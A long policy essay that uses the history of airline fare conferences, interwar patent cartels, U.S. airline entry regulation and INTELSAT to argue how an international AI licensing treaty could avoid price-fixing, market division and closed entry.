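American officials expected deals with smaller countries to put pressure on larger ones. If flights to Belgium and the Netherlands became cheap, travellers bound for Britain might fly through those countries instead, and the British would lose traffic. Toh concludes that this strategy worked. Britain accepted more liberal terms, and Germany signed a freer agreement partly because it feared losing traffic to the Dutch airline KLM.

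The immunity lasted much longer than the cartel's control over prices. In 1985 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, found that the conferences reduced competition but approved them anyway for the sake of foreign relations. It told IATA to reapply in five years. The department opened a review in 1990, which was still pending in 2003 when the Department of Justice asked it to resume work. The Federal Register (2007) announced that approval of the conferences for routes between the United States and Europe or Australia would end on 30 June 2007, 61 years after the Board had offered to approve them for one year.

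Europe moved faster. Its exemption for the conferences, in place since 1993, had an expiry date. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2006* (2006) gave the airlines a last short extension, until December 2006 for flights within the EU, June 2007 for routes to the United States and Australia, and October 2007 for other routes. The Commission asked IATA to justify continuing the exemption outside the EU. According to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, IATA did not supply data showing that passengers would still benefit, so the exemption ended.

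The first American approval, in 1946, had an expiry date, as the European exemption did, but that was not enough. In Europe the airlines also had to produce evidence, and they lost the exemption if they did not. The American review could stall for years while the airlines kept their immunity.

Neither decision deserves credit for a large fall in fares. Both IATA and the Commission said that fares would not change, because airline alliances, some of which had their own antitrust immunity, had already taken over much of the work of arranging connecting journeys. Earlier competition from charters and non-members probably did more for passengers.

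Airlines kept colluding after official price-setting ended. In 2001 IATA agreed to stop setting cargo rates jointly within the European Economic Area, but airlines were already running a separate air cargo price cartel, which lasted from December 1999 to February 2006. The courts took 20 more years to deal with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Σύμπραξη στην αγορά των αερομεταφορών εμπορευμάτων* (2026) announced that the court had rejected appeals by 12 airlines but reduced the fine on SAS Cargo.

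### What AI licensees could settle together

A technical rule can raise prices, so banning "price" from the agenda will not be enough. Airlines charge for bulky freight by converting its volume into a weight. IATA's formula counted 6,000 cubic centimetres as one kilogram, and in 2003 IATA asked the American government to approve a change to 5,000. Under the new formula, a box of 60,000 cubic centimetres that weighed 8 kilograms would have been charged as 12 kilograms instead of 10. The customer would have paid 20% more even if no airline had changed its price per kilogram.

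The airlines argued that cargo had become less dense and that planes often ran out of space before they reached their weight limit. That may have been true, but the Department of Justice pointed out that they had not explained why they needed to choose the new number together. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a new way to count tokens. If the new method counted 20% more tokens in the same document, every customer's bill would rise 20% even if the price per token stayed the same.

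A regulator could ask two questions about any proposed standard. Would the service stop working properly if licensees made different choices? And would the standard change a customer's bill if every licensee kept its listed prices the same? A common format for tickets passes both tests, while the freight formula fails both. Applied to AI, they suggest a division like this:

| Matter | Who should decide | Why |
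|---|---|---|
| Format for incident reports and safety-test results | Licensees together | Regulators and other developers need to be able to read them |
| Format for moving a customer's data to another developer | Licensees together | A common format makes it easier to switch |
| Method of counting tokens for billing | Each licensee | A joint change could raise every bill |
| Price of a service that uses several developers' models | Each licensee, for its own part | The seller can add the prices up |
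| Speed, usage limits and quality above the safety minimum | Each licensee | Customers benefit from the competition |
| Amount of computing power to build or sell | Each licensee, within any safety limit the regulator sets | An agreed shortage raises prices |

The United States has treated one IATA standard in roughly this way. The Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2014) tentatively approved a common data format for selling tickets. IATA had not requested antitrust immunity for the format. Airlines could ignore the standard, and ticket sellers had to be able to use it on equal terms. The approval did not cover any agreement on how airlines should sell their tickets, and IATA would have to complete any required government process before putting one into effect.

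The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, objected that 11 large airlines had worked on the plan for nearly a year before letting others take part. By then the largest firms may have made the most important choices. An AI regulator could avoid this by opening the first drafting meeting to small developers, licence applicants and customers.

The European regulation of 2006 had other rules worth copying. Meetings had to be open to any airline that flew a route or intended to, which would protect newcomers as well as established firms. Airlines had to give the Commission at least 10 days' notice so that it could send observers, and had to submit a full report within six weeks. They could not discuss how many seats would be available at the agreed fares, or what to pay travel agents.

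Those rules applied to meetings where airlines were allowed to discuss fares, and the Commission eventually decided that even these meetings were too risky. AI licensees should follow the same procedures for technical meetings and not discuss prices at them. A promise that agreed prices are only recommendations does not solve the problem. The Department of Justice argued that a common rate helps keep prices up even when airlines negotiate discounts, because it gives them a shared starting point.

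The treaty also needs a narrow rule for exemptions. American law lets the Department of Transportation approve an anticompetitive airline agreement if it meets a serious transport need or brings an important public benefit, and if no reasonable alternative would do less harm to competition. Good foreign relations can count as a public benefit, which is how the fare conferences survived in 1985. In an international AI regime, licensees could claim that almost any agreement among them helps foreign relations, so foreign relations should never be a ground for letting them fix prices.

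## Preventing licensees from dividing markets through technology agreements

Airlines could fix their fares openly because governments allowed it. In the 1920s and 1930s, many large manufacturers wanted similar protection from competition but had to worry about American antitrust law. They signed technology-sharing contracts that gave each company its own part of the world. A company with no rivals at home can set its own price, so the manufacturers often didn't need to agree on one. AI licensees will also have good reasons to share technology, especially for safety, and a badly drafted treaty could divide their markets in the same way.

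### How ICI and du Pont divided the world

The American chemical company du Pont and the British firm that later became part of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) openly divided the world trade in explosives in 1897. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries* (1951), the companies cancelled the agreement in 1906 because they knew it was illegal, then signed a "patents and processes" agreement with the same territories a year later. Several versions followed, and in 1923 Sir Harry McGowan, who later chaired ICI, called the one then in force "a camouflage to cover all relationships between the two companies".

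The 1929 version of the agreement between Du Pont and ICI ran for ten years and covered most of what they made. Du Pont's exclusive territory was North and Central America, except Canada, Newfoundland and the British possessions. ICI's was the British Empire, except Canada and Newfoundland. Each company could ask for an exclusive licence in its own territory to any of the other's inventions for the listed products. This included patents, secret processes and future inventions.

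Under the exclusive licences, even the company that made an invention lost the right to use it in the licensee's territory. If du Pont found a cheaper way to make an ordinary dye that anyone was free to sell, and ICI took a licence, du Pont could no longer use its own method in Britain. It could still sell dye made the old way, but each new licence would leave it further behind. J. K. Jenney, a du Pont official, wrote in a letter that the company granting licences would gradually lose the right to use the improvements that kept its product up to date. Jenney wrote that the company had no obligation to leave a territory, but that common sense would require it.

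If ICI or du Pont already had customers in the other's territory, it could keep them until the other was ready to take over. By 1939 the two companies had handed over nearly all of this business. The agreement also made it hard for outsiders to get the technology, since neither company could sublicense the other's inventions to them without written consent. At least twice, ICI's obligations to du Pont led it to drop plans to work with firms that wanted to sell in America.

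The rest of the world was open to both companies, where they often avoided competing by setting up joint companies. They had done this in Canada since 1911 and in Chile since 1921, and they added Argentina in 1934 and Brazil in 1938. Each joint company sold for both parents and divided the profit between them, so neither gained by undercutting the other.

Du Pont argued in its defence that it wanted ICI's technology and that the territories were a by-product of ordinary patent licensing. The companies did exchange some valuable technology. ICI made nylon for the British forces during the war, and du Pont made ICI's polythene for radar equipment. But du Pont used only about 7.7% of the patents it got from ICI, and ICI used about 15% of those it got from du Pont. The companies were supposed to pay for any difference in the value of what they exchanged. After 15 years and hundreds of inventions,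 they calculated the difference as $25,033. The judge did not believe it, and found that they had made the valuations to make the agreement look legal.

The court concluded that the companies could have shared technology just as well without dividing territories. A firm may share less if its partner can use the technology to take its customers, but a du Pont subsidiary was already exchanging technical information with British Xylonite, a plastics firm, with no understanding about markets. When ICI considered buying Xylonite, du Pont's managers expected to receive less technical help afterwards and ICI to ask for a territorial arrangement.

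In 1934 the companies changed the contract so that each could again use its own inventions in the other's territory. The change removed the most suspicious clause, but the judge found no evidence that it made any practical difference. A regulator should therefore read licensees' contracts and also check whether they actually sell in each other's home markets.

### Tungsten carbide, light bulbs and rubber

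In 1928 the German steelmaker Krupp assigned General Electric its American patent rights to tungsten carbide, a very hard material for cutting tools. In return, General Electric agreed to set a price for every licensed seller in the United States, including Krupp.

Krupp had recently quoted an American dealer about 10 cents a gram, or $45 a pound, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. General Electric Co* (1948). (Truthout's *Another One the MSM Missed GE Krupp Conspiracy Trial of 47* gives $48 a pound.) General Electric's first price was $1 a gram, or $453 a pound, when production cost between 6 and 12 cents a gram. Krupp complained that the new price was so high that it hindered its exports to America. In 1936 the two companies settled their quarrels by dividing the market. Krupp stopped exporting to the United States and Canada,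 and General Electric stopped exporting from those countries.

General Electric's subsidiary Carboloy also used patents to control newcomers. In 1932 a German inventor named Schwarzkopf arrived with a titanium carbide that made light cuts in steel better than anything Carboloy sold. Carboloy threatened to sue for patent infringement, and Schwarzkopf then signed a licence that limited the materials his company could make, let Carboloy control its prices, banned exports and gave Carboloy rights to the company's patents. Other licensees had to share their future patents too. The licence therefore strengthened the group that his product might have displaced. In 1940, 12 years after the first agreement, a court in Michigan held General Electric's main patents invalid.

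The members of a light-bulb cartel also controlled how long their product lasted. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) describes the 1924 agreement among the main manufacturers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. The group, known as the Phoebus cartel, set a standard life of 1,000 hours for a household bulb. EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History* says that bulbs had commonly lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours, while Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Light Bulb Cartel* puts the earlier figure at 2,500 or more. Members paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long or not long enough, or if they sold more than their quota, according to 1000Bulbs' *The Greatest Conspiracy You've Never Heard Of*, a blog post by a bulb retailer.

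It is unclear whether the Phoebus cartel's 1,000-hour standard for light bulbs harmed customers. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner, so a longer-lasting bulb can cost more to use. Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel* quotes Britain's Monopolies Commission, which in 1951 disputed that the cartel had shortened the life of bulbs to sell more of them. But even if 1,000 hours suited most people, the manufacturers could have printed each bulb's life and brightness on the box instead of fining members for offering something else. An AI safety standard should likewise set a minimum and never penalise a licensee for exceeding it.

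The most serious accusation against these agreements was that they left the United States short of synthetic rubber when Japan cut off supplies of natural rubber in the Second World War. In 1929 Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company IG Farben agreed, roughly, that Standard would keep to oil and IG Farben to chemicals. They later set up a joint company for processes that involved both. In 1942 Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a Senate committee that this arrangement had delayed the development of synthetic rubber in the United States. He said Standard had told IG Farben about its butyl rubber, while IG Farben had held back its practical knowledge of another synthetic rubber, Buna. Standard replied that without the agreements America would not have had the Buna patents.

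Both accounts can be true, because a patent does not contain everything needed to manufacture a product. IG Farben also had to consider the German government, which did not want a likely enemy to learn how to make rubber. A state-backed AI licensee could similarly collect its partners' technology under a sharing agreement while its government stopped it from giving much back.

ICI and du Pont's dealings over neoprene, another synthetic rubber, are better evidence that exclusive territories can cause delay. Du Pont told ICI about neoprene in 1931 and was willing to license it for the British Empire, but ICI could not decide whether to build a plant. Du Pont waited, selling through ICI from 1935, and the two did not sign a licence until 1941. ICI never made any neoprene. British customers could buy imports, but no other company got the chance to manufacture it in Britain. If the licence on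 offer had been non-exclusive, ICI's indecision would not have kept other companies from building plants.

### Making the companies license their patents

American courts condemned several of these arrangements after the war, since they had restricted American imports and exports. General Electric was guilty on every count. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Timken, an American maker of roller bearings that had divided world markets with its British and French affiliates. Timken argued that this was a joint venture and a way of licensing its trademark, but the court rejected both defences, as LexPlug's *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* explains. (Since 1984, American law has treated a parent and a subsidiary it wholly owns as a single company that cannot conspire with itself.)

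Cancelling a contract does not undo its effects, because the former partners still own the patents. *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries, Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1952) states that the remedy must also prevent the agreement's revival and restore competition. The best-known example of such a remedy comes from the market for titanium pigments, which make paint white. A 1920 agreement became the industry's worldwide "basic charter", according to the trial court's opinion, *United States v. National*. By the 1940s, National Lead and du Pont together controlled the whole American market, with hundreds of patents that nobody had tested in court.

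In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that made the companies license these patents to anyone who applied, at a uniform and reasonable royalty. The order also covered patents they obtained in the next five years. In return, a company could ask for a licence to the applicant's pigment patents, but had to pay a reasonable royalty for it. For three years, either side could require the licence to include written instructions for using the patented processes, at a reasonable charge. The companies could not use foreign patents to block exports from the United States and had to give up their joint shareholdings in certain foreign firms.

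The government also asked for free licences, for instructions to be available to any applicant, and for each company to sell a plant. The court refused, partly because it thought that making all the technical knowledge available would discourage research.

Later research suggests that compulsory licensing can increase innovation. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied the German chemical patents that the United States seized during the First World War and licensed to American firms. It found that American inventors obtained about 20% more patents in fields where firms received these licences than in similar fields where they did not. *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (Scherer, 1977) studied the companies that had to grant licences, rather than the recipients, and found no sign that they spent less on research than other firms.

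The effect seems to depend on whether newcomers can use what they learn. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) examines a 1956 settlement that made the Bell telephone company license all its existing patents free of charge. Innovation based on those patents rose for years in other industries, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out of the market. An AI start-up that receives the licensees' technology but cannot get a licence to build a frontier model would have the same problem.

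AI also depends more on secret know-how than on patents, so an order to license patents alone would probably achieve little. But some of that know-how is dangerous to publish. A possible compromise is to follow the pigment order, under which only firms that took a licence received detailed instructions. An AI regulator could order licensees to share methods with approved developers, and with applicants that meet its security rules, without making the methods public.

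### Drafting the clauses

A licensing treaty might include four kinds of clause that resemble the interwar contracts. Small changes in wording determine whether each one divides the market:

| Clause | Wording that would divide the market | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety technology | Each licensee may use the shared methods in its own territory. | Any licensee or qualified applicant may use the shared methods anywhere, on the same terms. |
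| National territories | Each licensee shall supply only the state that licensed it. | A licensee may supply any participating state whose published safety rules it meets. |
| Improvements | Licensees shall assign all future AI inventions to the group. | Licensees shall offer non-exclusive licences to their improvements to the shared safety methods. |
| Exports | Licensees in each bloc shall not sell in the other. | No licensee may export systems with the listed dangerous capabilities to the listed destinations. |

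Sharing safety technology has the clearest benefit. If one developer finds a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, everybody is safer when the others use it too. The treaty should not restrict which kinds of product a licensee may use the method in. *Regulation of Business* summarises a 1955 case in which machine-tool makers put their patents into a jointly owned company and gave each member its own field of use. The court held that this was illegal.

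The safety technology must also be available to applicants, who may need it to qualify for a licence. Britain's Monopolies Commission dealt with a similar problem in 1951, when members of one trade association supplied about 60% of the country's electric lamps. It recommended that members who sold lamp components should offer most kinds equally to members and non-members, and charge non-members no more than members (Hansard's *Electric Lamp Industry Monopolies*).

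The treaty should also list precisely which safety methods licensees share. In 1937 ICI and du Pont agreed to treat a product as covered by their agreement whenever they were unsure whether it was. If AI licensees did the same, they could end up sharing most of their research in the name of safety, and each would know that its rivals would soon also have any better model it developed.

Exclusive national territories are much harder to justify. A government that wants a developer it can hold responsible after an accident, or wants sensitive data to stay in the country, can require every supplier to appoint a local representative and store certain data locally. If a developer says it will not build expensive data centres without protection from competition, a direct subsidy would be better, as it would have been for weak national airlines. The treaty should therefore contain no exclusive territories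 and should forbid licensees from paying one another to leave a market, as ICI and du Pont did.

A duty to share improvements stops a developer from taking the group's safety methods, improving them slightly and then refusing to let anyone else use the result. But the duty could be too broad, as it was in Carboloy's licences. A newcomer whose main asset is a better model would gain little from inventing it if the established firms automatically received it. The duty should cover only the listed safety methods and expire after a set period, perhaps the five years in the pigment order. The inventor should be able to charge a reasonable royalty, except for urgent security fixes, which everyone should get immediately and free.

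Export rules are sometimes necessary, because a state may have good reason to keep a hostile government from getting a model that can help design weapons. But that reason applies only to particular capabilities and destinations, and would not justify a ban on selling translation software or customer service. A ban on all sales between blocs would divide the market between American and Chinese licensees, as the 1936 agreement did for General Electric and Krupp. Governments should write the lists of restricted capabilities and destinations themselves, without letting licensees negotiate over destinations, and each restriction should lapse unless the government renews it with a stated security reason.

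## Choosing the test for admitting new developers

A treaty that forbids licensees to divide markets can still protect them from competition if nobody else can get a licence. Whether newcomers can get one depends largely on what they have to prove. In the United States, for example, a law kept new airlines off the main domestic routes for about forty years, even though it set no limit on the number of airlines.

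### Proving that the public needed another airline

The U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) made it illegal to run an airline between states without a certificate. Airlines already in business that applied within 120 days and showed that they had operated continuously since May 1938 received certificates for their existing routes "upon proof of such fact only", unless their service had been inadequate and inefficient.

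A newcomer had to prove that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that "the public convenience and necessity" required it. Because necessity depended on the market rather than the applicant, an excellent applicant could still fail. If an airline already flew the route with seats to spare, passengers might like a cheaper rival, but it would be hard to show that they needed one. Any interested person could file a protest, including the airline that stood to lose customers.

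According to Michael Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, the established airlines had lobbied for the Act, and a lawyer for their trade association drafted it. Levine had been an attorney at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which administered the Act.

From 1938 to 1976 the Board did not certify a single new trunk airline (one that flies the major long-distance routes), although the industry grew more than a hundredfold. Levine (1976) points out in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* that mergers meanwhile cut the original 16 trunk airlines to ten. Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, counted 79 airlines that had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often to offer lower fares, and the Board had not granted a certificate to any of them.

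By Ascik's count, 86 new airlines started up in those years, but the Board limited their rights so that they would not compete directly with the trunk airlines. An AI authority could likewise point to dozens of small licensees as evidence of open entry while frontier development stayed closed to newcomers.

The Board could block an applicant without refusing it. In 1966 the charter company World Airways applied to fly between California and New York for $79. The Board gave the application low priority because it duplicated an existing service, and under the Board's rules an application lapsed after three years without a hearing. Levine had calculated that World would earn 30 to 40% on its investment with its planes only two-thirds to three-quarters full. By 1976 the ordinary fare was $174, and World had applied again at $89.

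In the early 1970s the Board stopped considering new routes altogether. For almost six years it refused to hear a single application, according to the economist Alfred Kahn, in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*

### What closed entry cost

The Board did not control flights that stayed within one state, so economists could compare its fares with those of airlines it had never licensed. Levine in 1965 and William Jordan in 1970 both studied California, where local airlines charged about half the Board's fares, according to *Air Transportation Deregulation* by Elizabeth Bailey, who served on the Board. Jordan's later paper, *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975), put regulated fares as much as 50 to 100% above what passengers would have paid without regulation.

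These are some of the fares that Levine and Bailey give:

| Route | Local airline | Fare under the Board |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco, 1976 | $22.50 | $44 |
| Dallas to San Antonio, 1976 | $25, or $15 at nights and weekends | $37 |
| San Francisco to Los Angeles (338 miles) against Boston to Washington (399 miles), 1974 | $18.75 | $41.67 |

The last comparison came up in Senate hearings that Edward Kennedy held in 1975. Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised the evidence. Over ten days of hearings, 72 witnesses testified (Kennedy, 1976, *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*).

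Defenders of the Board said that the local airlines operated under easier conditions. As Ascik reports, they flew busy routes, had no duty to serve small towns and rarely had to put up crews overnight. But the two routes in the hearings were about equally busy, with 915,000 passengers in California and 981,000 in the east, and the Federal Aviation Administration found that eastern weather added no cost. Kennedy's subcommittee asked the airlines' own trade association to explain the fare difference, which was $20 to $30 on most routes, and the association could account for only about $6 of it.

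Much of the rest came from how the airlines used their planes. American Airlines put 121 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 55% of them. The Californian airline PSA put 158 seats in the same plane and filled 60%. PSA therefore carried about 95 people per flight, compared with American's 67. If the flights cost the same to run, PSA's cost per passenger would be about 30% lower.

In 1977 the GAO, the government's auditors, checked another economist's estimate that fares would be lower without regulation and found it generally valid. They put the possible saving at $1.4 billion a year, though Ascik notes that opponents of reform disputed the GAO's assumptions.

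The trunk airlines charged high fares but earned only about 3% on equity in the early 1970s, partly because they spent the extra revenue on frequent flights and better service, as IATA's members had. Jordan adds that unions could win higher wages when no cheaper airline could enter and take the work. Low profits among AI licensees would therefore be poor evidence that new developers can enter the market.

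The test was also hard on anyone with a new kind of service. In 1975 Federal Express, which could use only very small planes, asked to fly five larger ones. The Board refused, so the company sent several small jets at a time on busy routes. Congress freed air cargo from these controls in November 1977, and Federal Express began buying jets seven times the size of its largest plane. A company can't easily prove that the public needs overnight delivery before most people have tried it. An AI start-up with an unusual design would have the same difficulty if it had to prove that the world needed its model.

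### Reversing the burden of proof

The major airlines and their unions opposed reform. In a 1977 debate in *Regulation* magazine, Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, called the proposals "re-regulation" and said they would need a bigger Board with a bigger budget.

But the Board had already begun to change. Alfred Kahn arrived in 1977 and, with colleagues including Bailey, made it easier to offer discounts. The Board also asked airlines to show why it should not open neglected airports such as Newark and Chicago's Midway to any carrier. It did this under the old law. The words "convenience and necessity" had never required the Board to shut out newcomers, but the Board could cite them to refuse almost anyone, and a later Board could have done so again.

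The U.S. Congress' *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (1978) removed most of that discretion on domestic routes. A new service now had to be "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity, where the old law had said "required by". The Board also had to assume that the service was consistent unless opponents supplied evidence showing otherwise. The new wording alone would not have shifted the burden of proof. An earlier Senate draft, according to Ascik's summary, also said "consistent with" but left the applicant to prove it.

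The applicant still had to prove that it was fit, willing and able. An AI treaty could divide the burden the same way, requiring a developer to show that it can keep its models secure and test them properly, but not that the market has room for it. Existing developers should have to pass the same safety test. If they received licences automatically, as the airlines did in 1938, they would have no reason to object to a test that nobody could pass.

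Some people may want to keep a version of the necessity test for AI, arguing that each extra developer is another target for thieves and another competitor in a race. This is a serious argument for limiting numbers, and airlines did not raise it in the same form. But states that accept it should set the limit openly and explain how they will allocate the places, because under a vague necessity test the incumbents could argue against each newcomer in turn.

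The 1978 Act also gave the Board 90 days to dismiss an application, send it to a hearing or start a simpler procedure. If it chose a hearing, it had 150 days to reach an initial decision and 90 more to issue a final one. If it missed the last deadline in a domestic route case, the initial decision took effect. Even the slowest ordinary case would take about 11 months, whereas World Airways had waited three years without result.

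Under the Act, airlines could no longer easily hold on to routes they did not fly. In 1976, airlines held certificates for 124 of the 500 largest nonstop markets that none of them served, according to Ascik. If an airline neglected a route for long enough and no more than one other airline was flying it, the Act required the Board to give a certificate to the first applicant that met the safety requirements, usually within 15 days.

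International air routes opened more slowly than domestic ones. The 1978 Act still made applicants prove that the public required a new foreign service. By 2017 a domestic airline had to show only that it was fit, willing and able, while the U.S. Code (2017) kept a convenience and necessity test for foreign routes. The drafters of an AI treaty may face similar pressure to keep a market test, because governments like to have something to bargain with.

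### What followed for fares and competition

According to research that Bailey cites, fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than they would have been under the Board's old pricing formula, a difference worth about $28 billion to passengers that year. Press reports that fares halved after inflation overstate the effect of deregulation, because they compare fares with those in 1977, and technology would have changed costs even if the Board had survived.

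Lasting competition came long after airlines gained the legal right to compete. Low-cost airlines had a few percent of the market in 1980, about 10% in 1995 and nearly 30% in 2007. Established airlines bought many of the early entrants. They also bought local carriers based in their main cities, as Northwest did with Republic and TWA with Ozark. By 2007 only seven airlines had 5% or more of the market, and Dempsey (2008), a critic of deregulation, describes the industry as very highly concentrated.

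In the 1980s and 1990s, the threat of entry did not keep fares down where one airline dominated. Fares were typically about 20% higher at airports where one airline carried at least half the passengers. Some economists had expected the threat to be enough, because a rival could easily move a plane to a profitable route.

Southwest was an exception. When it already served the airports at both ends of a route but did not yet fly between them, its presence cut fares by about 60% as much as actual entry would have. A licensed AI developer with its own data centres could put similar pressure on the leaders, but a start-up that only has the right to apply for a licence probably could not. An AI regime would also need to stop licensees from buying promising newcomers, since an open test does little good if established firms buy every successful entrant.

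### The accusation that AI licensing would do the same

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued early against AI licensing, when GPT-4 was among the best models. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the rules, and that governments would need more and more surveillance to catch them as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They thought licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

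They also warn that it would leave the best models with a handful of companies. A flaw in one model could then expose thousands of products, and employers using the same AI to screen candidates might all reject the same person. They describe the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves.

Both objections can be right, even though a few companies could not control a technology that anyone can afford. The cost of matching an old model keeps falling, while the cost of building the best one has risen to billions of dollars. If a treaty fixes its computing threshold, much smaller firms will eventually need licences too. Raising the threshold would spare them, but would also exempt systems that states once thought dangerous enough to license.

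The dispute became more personal in August 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. It would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

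A DMV is a fairly good model for open entry. It licenses anyone who passes the test, and other drivers cannot object that the roads are full. The Civil Aeronautics Board is a much better example of what Sacks fears. The point about queues is stronger, because an AI model can be out of date within months. Even the 11 months allowed under the 1978 Act would be too slow.

Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on the specific rules. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

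In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that a ten-person start-up could not afford independent testing or the staff to handle complex rules. An exemption would partly answer this criticism by sparing the start-up those costs as long as it stayed small or built less capable models. But the exemption would end just as the start-up began to challenge Anthropic, which is when the public would most want it to succeed.

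### Telling three barriers apart

The critics and Amodei are partly talking about different obstacles. A newcomer may fail the legal test, or be unable to pay for compliance, or lack the money for computing power. These need different remedies:

| Barrier | Would it exist without licensing? | Sign that it is keeping firms out | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | No | Well-funded, competent applicants get refusals or no answer | Ask only whether the applicant is safe, and set a deadline |
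| Fixed cost of compliance | Partly, since careful firms would pay for some testing and security anyway | Firms stop growing just below the threshold | Provide public testing and charge fees according to revenue |
| Computing power | Yes | Few firms apply even though the test is clear and cheap | Give newcomers access to computing power on fair terms |

Compliance costs burden small firms most because many of these costs are the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose that audits, tests and security cost every licensee $65 million a year. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would pay 0.1% of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $100 million would pay 65%.

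An exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million would spare that developer only until it outgrew the limit. It would then owe about 13% of its revenue, which might be more than its profit. Thieves would also want a dangerous model just as much if a small firm had made it. It would be safer to reduce what small developers pay for testing and security than to exempt them from the requirements.

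The Californian airlines could start with old planes bought from the trunks or from government surplus, so the legal test was the main thing keeping such firms off the big interstate routes. But Amodei argues that AI tends towards concentration anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. An open licensing test would therefore probably bring in fewer new firms in AI than in airlines, and a lack of entrants would not by itself prove that the test was unfair.

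Licensing could still make the computing barrier worse. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a newcomer might need a record of compliance to get a licence, but also need a licence to rent the computers it would use to build that record. To avoid this, the authority would have to let applicants train their first large model under supervision before they qualified for a full licence.

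## Writing entry rules into the licensing treaty

Congress could open American air routes by changing one law, but an AI treaty would have to bind many governments. Some of them will own or favour a licensee, so the treaty's entry rules must be hard for an unwilling regulator to evade. The treaty governing INTELSAT, an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites, had a particularly bad entry rule.

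### How INTELSAT judged its rivals

INTELSAT began in 1964 as a cooperative of states, owned mostly by national telephone monopolies that were also its main customers. When the members negotiated a permanent treaty, the United States wanted a single system for the whole world, while France and others wanted the right to build regional ones. The compromise they reached in 1971 allowed separate systems that would not harm INTELSAT economically (Schwartz 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*).

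Under Article XIV(d) of INTELSAT's treaty, any member planning a separate international system had to consult the organisation first, partly "to avoid significant economic harm", a phrase the article did not define. A board of the telephone companies that owned INTELSAT advised on each proposal, with votes weighted by how much each company used the satellites. An assembly of governments, with one vote each, then made the finding. In principle the governments could overrule the companies, but the White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* cites an estimate that in 92% of cases the government had chosen the telephone company that was its country's owner to represent it in the assembly.

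At first, the test did not seem to block entry. By 1986 INTELSAT had considered six separate systems, including a European and an Arab one, and had found no significant harm from any of them. Members' own telephone monopolies ran several of these systems.

Private companies had more trouble. *Lost in Space* (Hahn and Kroszner, 1990), which argues for opening the market, reports that INTELSAT counted almost every circuit on a private satellite as one lost from its own system. This assumed that a cheaper or better service would attract no new customers. In 1984, while the private companies were applying to the American government, INTELSAT's members adopted a resolution against dealing with them. In July 1989, INTELSAT found that the American company Orion would cause significant economic harm. It let Orion go ahead only after the American and British governments assured it that the service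 would stay limited.

PanAmSat, the first private American rival, launched its satellite in 1988, four years after applying. Building and launching a satellite usually took three to five years, according to the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996), so INTELSAT did not cause all of that delay. The American government also put up its own barrier to protect INTELSAT. It wanted private satellites kept off the public telephone network, which accounted for more than half of INTELSAT's revenue, and the FCC, the American communications regulator, adopted that restriction in 1985.

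Schwartz explains that INTELSAT's findings were not legally binding. But a rival still needed permission to operate in each country it served, and to carry telephone calls it needed a connection to the local network, which usually belonged to one of INTELSAT's owners. Incumbents with only an advisory role under an AI treaty could similarly obstruct newcomers if they also control computing power that newcomers need.

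INTELSAT's defenders said rivals would take the profitable routes and leave it unable to serve poor countries at the same price. But PanAmSat began with service between the United States and South America, not on the busy North Atlantic route. AI licensees could similarly argue that competition would take away the profits that pay for their safety research. The treaty should not accept this as a reason to refuse a licence.

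By the mid-1990s INTELSAT was phasing out the test by treating systems below a certain size as harmless. INTELSAT became a private company in July 2001, according to the FCC, and later merged with PanAmSat.

### Seven clauses and ways round them

The World Trade Organization's *Telecommunications Services Reference Paper*, which governments began attaching to their WTO commitments in 1997, has better wording, as does the European Union's Services Directive of 2006, which limits how member states may license businesses. The draft below adapts both to AI.

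| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Published conditions | The authority shall publish every safety condition and may not refuse an applicant on any other ground. |
| Deadline | The authority shall decide within 90 days. It may ask for missing information once, in the first 15 days. |
| Burden of proof | The authority shall grant the licence unless it shows that the applicant fails a published condition. |
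| Written reasons | A refusal shall state the condition, the evidence and what the applicant would have to change. |
| Appeal | The applicant may appeal to an independent body that can grant the licence itself. |
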